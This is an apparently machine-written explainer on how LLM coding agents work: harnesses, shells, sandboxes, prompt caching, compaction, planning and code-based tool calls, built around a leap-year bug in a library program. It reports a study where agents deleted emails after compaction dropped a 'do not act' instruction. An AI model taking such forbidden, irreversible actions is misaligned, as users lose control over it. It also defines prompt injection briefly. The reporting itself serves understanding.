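# Code execution, file access and sandboxes for LLM agents

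## The parts of an agent that uses a computer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, which announced the first tools for its chatbot, explained that a model can only "emit text" and that another process has to act on any instructions in that text. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool may do one narrow thing, such as searching the web, or it may give the agent a whole computer, where the model's text can start programs and change files.

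A small example shows the parts. A lending library keeps its records with a Python program, in which one function counts how many days late a book came back. The project also has tests, short pieces of code that run a function on a case with a known answer and check that the result matches. One test fails because the function gives one day for a book due on 28 February 2024 and returned on 1 March. The right answer is two, because 2024 was a leap year. A developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it.

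### Model and harness

The model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that software splits text into. Each token is an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains in describing OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process in one call, including both those it reads and those it writes. The developer's request, the code the model has looked at and the output of earlier commands all have to fit inside it. Apart from that text, the model has only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

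The harness is the program around the model. It builds the prompt (the text that goes into the context window), carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for where the system keeps its state, how it recovers from failures, when it checks its work and when it stops.

A tool call is structured model output that specifies an action for the harness to carry out. In Codex, a call to run a command is a short record that holds the name of the tool, the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. For the library program, the model's first output might be a record that names `pytest`, a common program for running Python tests. Nothing runs until the harness reads the record and starts the command. The harness then adds whatever the command prints to the next prompt. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang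 and Arunachalam, 2026) states that a model that "uses a tool" in fact "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it.

The harness can reject a call, wait for the developer's approval, shorten the output or run the command on another machine. The model's only information about what happened is the text returned to it.

The rest of the repair follows the same pattern. The test output shows a one instead of a two, so the model issues a tool call to read the file with the function, which gives February 28 days even in leap years. The model then issues calls to edit the file and rerun the test. Once the test passes, the model writes a message to the developer instead of another tool call, and the harness returns control to the developer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates almost the same sequence with a real coding agent, Qwen Code. Its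 harness sends the full conversation history with every new call to the model, so the prompt grows with each step. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the history nearly fills the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue.

Writers do not agree on these names. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness itself, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that others call the harness a scaffold. Whatever the names, the distinction between model and harness matters in practice because each can change without the other. Ben Sghaier's team kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 software repair tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Fifty tasks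 on a single harness are too few to rule out a small gain. But the increase in tokens and tool calls cannot have come from the model, which users tend to blame when an agent gets worse after an update.

### Shell, file system and sandbox

The shell is the text interface through which a person or a program gives commands to a computer. It suits a language model well because both the commands and the replies are text. Xu and colleagues point out that a shell can run programs in any language installed on the machine, search through files or start a web server, whereas OpenAI's earlier Code Interpreter tool ran only Python.

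The file system is the set of folders and files where the computer keeps data between commands. In the library example, the product of the work is a changed file, and the closing message to the developer only reports it. Files also save space in the context window. Xu and colleagues advise developers to put large inputs in the file system and let the model open the parts it needs, because an overfilled prompt is expensive and hard for the model to navigate.

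The shell is risky because it is so general. A tool that can run the library's tests can also delete the project or send its contents to an outside address. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and other resources a program can reach. Many sandboxes are containers, which package a program with the files it needs and run it apart from the rest of the machine. For the failing test, a sandbox might let commands write to the project folder and read Python's own libraries but block network access. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) add in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design, that a controlled environment is also reproducible, which makes failures easier to diagnose and changes easier to undo.

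A sandbox constrains only the programs that run inside it. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside services to a model, must enforce their own limits. So an agent whose shell has no network access could still alter the library's loan records if its harness also offered a database tool with write permission.

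Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material such as a web page or a comment in a source file, and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction from the user. NIST, the US standards institute, tests agents for this weakness by giving them a legitimate task during which they encounter data that directs them to a malicious one.

### Disposable and persistent environments

The harness or a hosting service creates a disposable environment from a standard recipe for one task or session, then deletes it. A persistent environment is a machine, workspace or data store whose state outlasts the task. A container can be either, depending on how long its state lasts.

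One agent can use both. Suppose a service creates a temporary container for the library repair and copies the project into it. The agent can install packages, try out edits and break things there, and all of it disappears with the container. The developer then asks how many past fines the bug affected. To find out, the agent queries the library's loan database from inside the container. The database existed before the container and will still exist after the container is gone.

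The connection's permissions now matter more than the container. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists ready-made MCP connectors for databases, including one that allows only read queries on a PostgreSQL database and another that gives full access to a SQLite database. The agent can count the incorrect fines with a read-only connection, but full access also lets it correct or corrupt them, and deleting the container will not undo those changes.

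The corrected function also has to get out of the container. It usually goes to the project's repository, which keeps the code and every earlier version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for agents, which connects the container to the repository when the container starts, so the agent can send changes back without handling the access token. The service also logs everything that happens in a session and stores the log outside the container, so the log survives if the container fails. The harness then passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and a new container built from the same recipe can take over.

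Companies also use "persistent" for shorter spans. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Code Interpreter ran code in a "persistent session" with "ephemeral disk space". The session lasted from one command to the next within a conversation, and New Atlas reported that the disk space stayed available until the chat ended or timed out. Under the definitions above, this is a disposable environment. A snapshot, which is a saved state that someone can restore or copy, can preserve part of such an environment after it ends.

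### From ReAct to hosted computers

The pattern of alternating between reasoning and tool use developed before models were given computers to use. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's model PaLM-540B to write out its reasoning, choose an action and read the result before going on. For answering questions, its only actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer.

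On a fact-checking test, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without any actions. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers examined a sample of wrong answers to these questions by hand and attributed 56% of the failures of reasoning alone to invented facts, but none of ReAct's. ReAct failed more often through faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck and repeating the same step.

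Code execution reached a mass-market chatbot in March 2023, when OpenAI launched Code Interpreter alongside its other plugins, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT* reported. Users could upload files, have the model write and run Python on them, and download the results. The code had no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it the right trade-off to start with. Zhou and colleagues count two open-source projects from the same year, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, among the earliest harnesses. Both put a model in a loop with a task queue, stored memory and web access.

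Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave a model a Linux computer, real software faults to repair, and commands designed to suit the model. A file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, and an editor rejected changes that introduced syntax errors and prompted the model to try again. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the system solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from faults in popular Python projects. The best earlier system, which could not run anything, had solved 3.8%.

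That comparison mixes two models, since the earlier record belonged to Claude 3 Opus. A smaller experiment on 300 of the tasks used GPT-4 Turbo throughout and separates the contributions better. The model solved 2.67% when a search system gave it the relevant files and it had one attempt to write the repair. With an ordinary shell it solved 11%, and with the purpose-built commands 18%. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.46 and then $1.67. The rates are now of historical interest, but in this experiment more of the gain came with the plain shell than with the purpose-built commands.

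Up to this point, developers who wanted such an agent generally had to set up the computer themselves, but by 2026 model companies were renting it out with the model. The service that Xu and colleagues presented in March 2026 runs the model's shell commands in a container hosted by OpenAI, with a file system, optional databases and a network connection. Code Interpreter had blocked the internet altogether, but this service sends outgoing requests through a checkpoint that allows only approved destinations. OpenAI also trains its models, from GPT-5.2 onwards, to propose shell commands. Anthropic's service separates the parts further and creates a container only when the model first calls for one.

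An agent like the one in the library can now do most of what a programmer could do by typing. This raises three questions. What can it do with the computer that it could not do by reading the code alone? What can it reach from there, such as the project folder, the loan records or the open internet? What remains when it has finished, besides a function that handles leap years?

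## The loop of observing, planning and acting

A minimal harness can run an agent's loop with only a few lines:

```
prompt = instructions + tool definitions + description of environment + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(prompt)
    add output to prompt
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        result = carry out the call, or refuse it
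        add result to prompt
    if prompt is too long:
        prompt = compact(prompt)
```

The model observes when a result enters its prompt, and acts when it writes a tool call. It plans in the text it writes before or between tool calls, not in a separate step of the loop. Some harnesses also provide a planning tool, such as the one in Codex that updates a written task plan.

The repair of the library program takes five calls to the model:

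| Call | New in the prompt | Output of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting prompt and the developer's request | Tool call: run the tests |
| 2 | One test fails, with 1 day instead of 2 | Tool call: read the file with the function |
| 3 | The function's code | Tool call: correct February in leap years |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | Tool call: run the tests again |
| 5 | All tests pass | Message to the developer |

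The model retains nothing between calls. It can describe the whole repair at call 5 only because the harness has resent every earlier step.

### One turn in Codex

The starting prompt contains much more than the developer's request. Bolin writes that the prompt in Codex begins with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by the tool definitions and instructions specific to the model. Codex then describes the sandbox, including which folders commands may write to, whether they can access the network, and when the model should ask for approval. This description can influence what the model tries, but the sandbox determines what a command can do. Codex then adds any standing instructions from the user, followed by the current folder, the name of the shell and, finally, the request.

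Each message also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. The sandbox description has the developer role, so it outranks the request to fix the test.

This fixed material takes up space before any work begins. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes an example session in which the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, the agent's notes from earlier sessions 680, and information about the environment 280.

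When the model generates a command call, Codex appends the call and its output to the prompt as two records linked by a shared identifier. It also appends the model's reasoning, both as a short readable summary and as an encrypted version that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Codex does not change the earlier records, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

A turn ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. If the developer replies, Codex adds the reply to the history and starts the next turn with all of it. This rule depends only on the form of the output, so the turn ends whether the model has fixed the bug or wrongly says it has. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule for tasks in which agents had to reproduce research papers. Because agents tended to stop early, the harness answered any message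 without a tool call by telling the model that it had plenty of time left and should take the next step.

### The cost of resending the history

Suppose the starting prompt has B tokens and each step adds a tokens, counting both the model's output and the result. The first call then reads B tokens, the second B + a, and the last of n calls B + (n−1)a. The total input is

B + (B + a) + (B + 2a) + … + (B + (n−1)a) = nB + an(n−1)/2

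because the whole numbers from 0 to n−1 add up to n(n−1)/2. The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second roughly with its square.

With B = 10,000 and a = 1,000, the model reads 60,000 tokens over the five calls of the library repair. It reads 500,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,725,000 tokens over a task with 50 calls, and 5,950,000 over one with 100. The last prompt of the 50-call task contains all the earlier ones and is only 59,000 tokens long, so the other 1,666,000 tokens are repeats.

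Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated computation. Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt and calculates intermediate values for each token. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can store them and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with the same tokens. If the provider has cached every earlier prefix, the model processes only 59,000 new tokens in the 50-call task. The total number of new tokens then grows in proportion to the number of calls.

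Codex still sends the full text with each request. OpenAI's service lets a harness refer to a previous response instead of resending it, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option because self-contained requests are simpler for providers and also work for customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. He also says that running the model takes far more resources than sending the text.

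A small change near the start of the prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it. Codex once listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Switching models or changing the list of tools also causes them. To avoid cache misses when the user changes the sandbox settings or the current folder during a session, Codex adds a new message at the end of the prompt and leaves the old description in place.

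*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching with a web research agent that had a 10,000-token system prompt. The researchers ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method. The best method for each model cut the cost by 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first token of a response arrived 6% to 31% sooner. Caching everything, however, delayed GPT-4o's first token by 9%. The researchers suspect that storing tool results that no later request will use takes time.

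They also found that caching only the system prompt saved about as much money as caching the whole history, and they recommend it as the most consistent method. That advice may not apply to long coding tasks, because the histories they tested were small compared with the system prompt. In the 50-call example, the history accounts for 1,225,000 of the 1,725,000 tokens.

### Shortened output, parallel commands and compaction

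Caching makes a long prompt cheaper but no shorter, so the history can still fill the context window. A harness can also limit how much output enters the prompt, since a test run may print thousands of lines. In OpenAI's hosted service, Xu and colleagues explain, the model sets an output limit for each command, and the service returns the beginning and end of the output with a note that it has cut the middle. This works well when a test program prints its summary last. But if 200 tests fail and only the ninetieth error message reveals the cause, the model won't see that message. It has to run that test alone, or save the output to a file and search it.

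The same service can run several commands at once in separate sessions, which saves time on independent jobs such as searching different folders. The model writes all of these commands before it sees any results, so it cannot use one result to choose the next command. Commands can also interfere with each other if they touch the same files. For example, if one command edits the library function while another runs the tests, the output may not show whether the tests ran on the old code or the new.

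Compaction removes material the model has already seen. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, the model summarized the conversation, and Codex continued from the summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the prompt passes a set length. One example in OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* uses a threshold of 200,000 tokens. The shortened history includes an encrypted item that carries forward the earlier state and reasoning. Developers cannot read this item, so they cannot check directly whether it still contains a particular instruction.

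Anthropic's service replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. *Compaction overview* recommends this partly because the quality of responses falls as a conversation grows. A harness can also delete content by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results while keeping the rest of the conversation. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, a placeholder replaced each old result, but the call's name and arguments remained. The model could see that it had read a file, but had to read it again to get the contents.

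Compaction also reduces the amount of resent text. If the harness replaces the first 25 steps of the 50-call task with a 2,000-token summary, the total input falls from 1,725,000 to 1,185,000 tokens, including the call that writes the summary. However, the new prompt matches the old one only in its fixed opening, so the cached history can't be reused.

Compaction affects results less than one might expect. Salle and colleagues gave agents long research and programming tasks and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. None of the other methods they tried, including saving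 the full history to a file, did better than having the model summarize its own work. The study covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting.

Summarization affected the retention of instructions more than it affected scores. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. The harness asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that is left out cannot be recovered. The number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

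Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. An agent can recover its progress by reading the files it has written, but a rule that the user stated once may exist only in the prompt. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For the library agent, "count February correctly" would probably survive because the test checks it, but "do not change the loan records" is more likely to be lost.

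An agent can do damage when compaction drops an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13, so some deletions happened even with the instruction in view.

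Estimates of how often summaries drop instructions vary widely. Wang's team found that summaries kept only 17% of the constraints the team had planted in long conversations, while Salle's team found that 81% survived in real sessions. Wang's lower figure may partly reflect the test setup, since many of the planted constraints were in conversations stitched together from unrelated ones, and small open models wrote most of the summaries. Stitching cannot fully explain the losses, though, because no method that Wang's team tested kept more than 29% of the constraints that came from real GitHub issues. The team also tested a separate program that copies constraints out of the conversation and attaches them to the summary, and it kept more than 90% of the planted ones.

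### Why ReAct put reasoning between actions

The loop can run on tool calls alone, but Yao and colleagues argued in 2022 that it works better when the model also writes out its reasoning. They treated a thought as an extra kind of action. An ordinary action, such as opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen, affects the environment and produces an observation. A thought does neither, but it stays in the prompt, where later steps can use it. The model can use thoughts to split a goal into parts, track which parts are done, or change the plan after an unexpected result.

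Actions also support reasoning, because a search can replace an invented fact before it spoils the later steps.

To test whether the thoughts helped, the researchers removed them from the examples in the prompt and kept the actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model completed 71% of 134 games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. With the worst of the six prompts that included thoughts, it completed 48%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to divide up the goal or lost track of the state of the house. On 500 shopping tasks in a simulated web store, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, while human experts reached 59.6%. On questions answered from Wikipedia, thoughts raised the score by about two percentage points.

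The content of the thoughts mattered too. When the researchers limited them to the current state and what remained to be done, the best result in the household game fell from 71% to 53%.

In these experiments, PaLM-540B learned to write thoughts from a few handwritten examples in its prompt. Current models learn to reason during training, and Codex passes their reasoning from one call to the next. Recent research has therefore focused on narrower questions, such as how often an agent should plan and whether it follows its plan.

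### When an explicit plan helps

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had the model Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. Intermediate intervals gave the best results in both a survival game and a search through a partly hidden network. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. The researchers argue that an agent should replan only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra tokens, time and instability, since a new plan can undo the old one before it has had time to work.

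They present ReAct as always planning. That fits its question-answering experiments, where the model wrote a thought before every action, but in the household game and the web store, Yao's team let the model choose when to write one. The finding is therefore evidence against planning at every step more than against ReAct as a whole.

When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan always or never. Training worked better. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained first on examples with plans and then by trial and error in the game, slightly outscored a 70-billion-parameter model without this training and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

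*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a software repair agent whose standard prompt contains a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the change. Without this plan, all four models tested solved fewer tasks. They still followed parts of it, presumably because they had learned the routine in training.

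A poor plan could be worse than none. Deleting the reproduction or checking step from the plan lowered results, and overall did more damage than removing the whole plan. Part of that damage came from DeepSeek-R1, which often started writing malformed tool calls when the plan changed. Adding steps could also hurt. When the plan began with running the project's existing tests, the long output led DeepSeek-V3 to start setting up the test environment, and it solved fewer tasks.

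All these plans were only text in a prompt, which the model could ignore. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared such plans with ones that the harness enforced. In the enforced version that worked best for software repair, one part of the system divided the task into subgoals, gave each to a worker and combined the results. The shares of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, were:

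| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

A text plan helped only one of the three models. Between 12% and 25% of the runs with a text plan completed the planned steps in order, and longer plans generally did worse. The automatic check that produced these figures agreed only modestly with human judges, although the judges agreed no better with each other.

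The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of enforcement, because the researchers tried four kinds of plan on every task and reported the best. When each model chose the kind of plan itself, it solved fewer tasks (41.5%, 31.3% and 25.7% respectively), but still more than with plans as text. The gain looked far larger on a household game, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek, but the best method there had more than one attempt at each task, because it carried out several plans and picked the most promising result.

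### How feedback corrects errors, and when it fails

Much of the loop's value comes from what the agent learns while acting, because no plan can cover everything in advance. If the model misspells a variable in the library function, the next test run prints the error and the line number, and the model can correct the mistake in its following call. It would not have this information if it had to write the repair in one attempt.

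Agents can respond very differently to the same feedback. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. On one task, two agents took 32 steps each. The first read the code, tried several repairs that failed, and eventually passed a test. The second, which used the older model GPT-4, changed the code at its first step and then alternated between edits and errors until it ran out of steps or gave up.

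Across the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks, as did those that spent more of their steps on testing. However, one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. These correlations do not show that making a weak agent read first would improve it. The same study found that the choice of model explained most of the differences, and stronger models may be better at both reading and testing.

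The number of steps an agent takes is a poor warning sign of failure. Every agent took longer on tasks it failed than on tasks it solved, but harder tasks take longer whatever the outcome. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were on average 10% longer.

Incorrect feedback can also cause repeated failure. Suppose the library agent writes its own test and counts both the due date and the return date, so that it expects three days instead of two. A correct repair then fails the test, and each failure leads the agent to change working code. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in tasks that agents failed with the standard plan but solved without it. The plan told them to write a test first, the test was wrong, and they repeatedly tried to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct repair, although they may have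 remembered the solution from training.

The opposite error is harder to notice because the agent's tests pass. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only small changes but that all 19 agents failed. The best agent found the right file every time, but in 10 cases it misjudged where the change belonged or how far it should go. In one case, a plotting program doubled an image's resolution each time it saved and reloaded a figure. The agent changed the display code in four files, while the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Its own tests could not reveal the mistake because they were based on the same misunderstanding.

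An agent can also drift from the task without any error message. As the history grows, the original request becomes a smaller part of the prompt, and the latest output may lead the agent into unrelated work, such as exploring another folder. Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan every five steps, which reduced this drift and raised the number of solved tasks for all four models.

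## Acting by writing and running code

The library agent repaired the function with four tool calls. The developer next asks how many past fines the bug affected. Answering this takes more work because the agent has to check every loan in the database. It could use predefined tools, shell commands or a program it writes itself.

A predefined tool does one job, and the model usually calls it by writing JSON, a text format for structured data. For example, a `get_loan` tool might take a loan number and return that loan's record. The full record enters the prompt, and the model has to write another call to get the next one.

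A single shell command can search the whole project for other code that uses the faulty function, even if nobody built a tool for that search.

A program can combine many operations and choose between them as it runs, without another call to the model. The agent can run the program through the shell, which lets the program access whatever the shell can. In programmatic tool calling, the program instead calls predefined tools as if they were ordinary functions.

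Shell commands and programs overlap in practice. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for agents to act in two sets of office tasks. When agents had only a shell, 94% of their calls on one set and 97% on the other joined several commands or used other programming features, such as loops.

### How a program keeps data out of the prompt

Suppose the database holds 10,000 loans, each record takes up 50 tokens, and a `get_loans` tool returns 100 loans at a time. With direct calls, 100 results of 5,000 tokens each add 500,000 tokens to the prompt. If the starting prompt has 10,000 tokens and the harness resends the history each time, the model processes about 26 million tokens over 101 model calls. Perfect caching would cut the new tokens to 510,000, and requesting several pages at once would reduce the resending. But all 10,000 records would still have to fit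 in the context window, and the model would have to compare the dates by reading them.

Instead, the model can write this program in a single tool call:

```
affected, unread = [], []
for page in range(100):                 # 100 pages of 100 loans
    try:
        loans = get_loans(page)
    except TimeoutError:
        unread.append(page)             # note the gap and carry on
        continue
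    for loan in loans:
        if loan["returned"] is None:    # book still on loan
            continue
        late = (loan["returned"] - loan["due"]).days
        if late > 0 and late != loan["days_charged"]:
            affected.append(loan["id"])

print("Affected fines:", len(affected))
print("Examples:", affected[:20])
print("Pages not read:", unread)
```

The outer loop requests one page after another. If a request times out, the program records the page number and continues, so one failure does not end the run. A branch inside the loop skips books that readers still have. For each remaining loan, the program compares the true number of days late with the number the library charged for. Python's date arithmetic handles leap years correctly. The loan records stay in the program's memory, and only the three printed lines reach the model.

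If those lines take up 200 tokens, the output is 2,500 times smaller than the records. Assuming the program takes 300 tokens, the model reads 10,000 tokens in the first call and 10,500 in the second.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works when the tools belong to the developer and the program runs in Anthropic's container. When the program calls a function such as `get_loans`, it pauses, and the service sends a tool request to the developer's harness. The harness returns the records, which go to the waiting program, not the model. If the harness takes longer than about four minutes, the program receives a timeout error, which it can handle as in the example. A program can also stop early, for instance once it has found one working server in a list.

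### CodeAct

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of action formats, testing 17 models with actions written in Python, in JSON and in a fixed text format. In their method, CodeAct, the model writes each action as Python code, and an interpreter returns the output or the error message.

The first experiment asked for a single tool call at a time, so loops and variables could not help. Python gave the best result for 8 of the 17 models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with Python, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it specifically on JSON calls.

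The second experiment used 82 tasks that the researchers wrote, in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most required several calls to several tools, and the agent had at most ten turns. Python was best, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON.

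GPT-4 was worse with Python on single calls but about 20 points better when it could combine them, which suggests that the gain came from combining operations, not from greater familiarity with Python. The ten-turn limit probably added to the gain, since the other formats allowed only one tool call per turn. Code did not help weak models much. No open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and Anthropic's small Claude Instant solved 31.7% with JSON but 20.7% with code.

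### Token savings in 2025 and 2026

As developers connected agents to more services, tool definitions took up more of the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example with five services, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, proposed presenting each tool as a code file in a folder. The agent lists the folder, reads only the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The program can also pass results from one tool to another without sending them through the model. When the model calls each tool itself, copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting into a sales database sends the text through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens.

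The 98.7% reduction is an illustration, and Anthropic measured smaller savings. On complex research tasks, programmatic tool calling cut average token use from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the company's documentation reports 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, programmatic calling cost about 8% more and did not improve scores.

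Outside researchers also found large reductions in token use, along with a new source of error. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, using an analysis fixed in advance. The models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens when they wrote programs than when they called tools directly. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano, while Gemma-4-26B's small gain was within the margin of error.

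These results depended on telling the model what each tool returns. When Rai removed those descriptions, success with programs fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, below their scores with direct calls. With direct calls, the model sees one result before it writes the next call, but when it writes a program, it has to write code for results whose layout it may never have seen. For instance, to write the library program, the model has to know in advance that the field is named `days_charged`.

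Models also differ in how reliably they write correct programs. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 function-calling tasks. Eleven did at least as well when they called functions with programs as with JSON. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs, because they often wrote the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made the script fail. Two GPT-5.6 models gained the most from programs, 10.6 points each, but they had scored lower with JSON than the much older GPT-4o, so part of their gain may reflect a weakness with JSON.

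### Combining operations or reaching more of them

Unlike direct calls, programs and shells can combine operations, and they may allow operations that no predefined tool offers. Mak and colleagues' experiment helps to separate these effects because one group of agents could write programs, but those programs could call only the predefined tools. TheAgentCompany simulates work at a software company, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. Both benchmarks award partial credit. The table gives the average score and cost per task.

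| Tasks and model | Direct tool calls | Programs over the same tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% ($1.20) | 52.9% ($0.64) | 69.4% ($0.37) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% ($0.66) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 67.1% ($0.56) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% ($0.73) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 48.5% ($0.48) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% ($0.52) | 37.8% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |

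Programs that called the fixed tools were always cheaper than direct calls, but they scored clearly higher in only one of the four comparisons. The shell scored higher in all four, and adding the fixed tools to it did not detectably improve the results. For these two strong models, combining operations mainly saved money, while the shell's wider range of possible actions seems to explain most of the improvement in scores. The size of the gap depends on the tools, though. Mak's team wrote its own set of 60 tools for TheAgentCompany, and a fuller set might have done better.

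*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports an even larger gap on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with a shell completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with widely used MCP tools completed 33% to 39%. Having more tools did not guarantee better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the tasks on ServiceNow, where it had 83 specialized tools, and 55.6% on ERPNext, where it had seven general ones. Replacing the specialized tools with a single tool that could send any request to the platform closed most of the gap to the shell. The shell's main advantage was therefore flexible access to the platform, which a sufficiently general tool can also provide.

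The choice of tools has less effect on results when every agent can already run code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs. The agents had their usual tools, a shell but no editing tools, or only a tool for running code. Pass rates with the code-only version were within three percentage points of those with the cheapest alternative. In 2024, SWE-agent's purpose-built commands had clearly outperformed a plain shell, but with a much weaker model.

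Running code alone was 24.6% cheaper for Claude Code on computing tasks and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on repairs. It cost 14.4% more for Claude Code on repairs, although this difference was not statistically significant. On those repairs, Claude Code wrote 40% more output, at least partly because it had to express every edit as a script.

Specialized editing tools can also prevent mistakes. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) reports that structured actions for reading and editing code reduced editing errors by 76% to 88% for capable models.

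### What running code verifies

Running code gives an agent evidence that it could not get by reading, but only about the parts that ran. If the program that counts fines finishes, the agent knows that Python could interpret it and that no line that ran caused an unhandled error. If a test passes, the agent also knows that the function gave the expected answer for the tested input.

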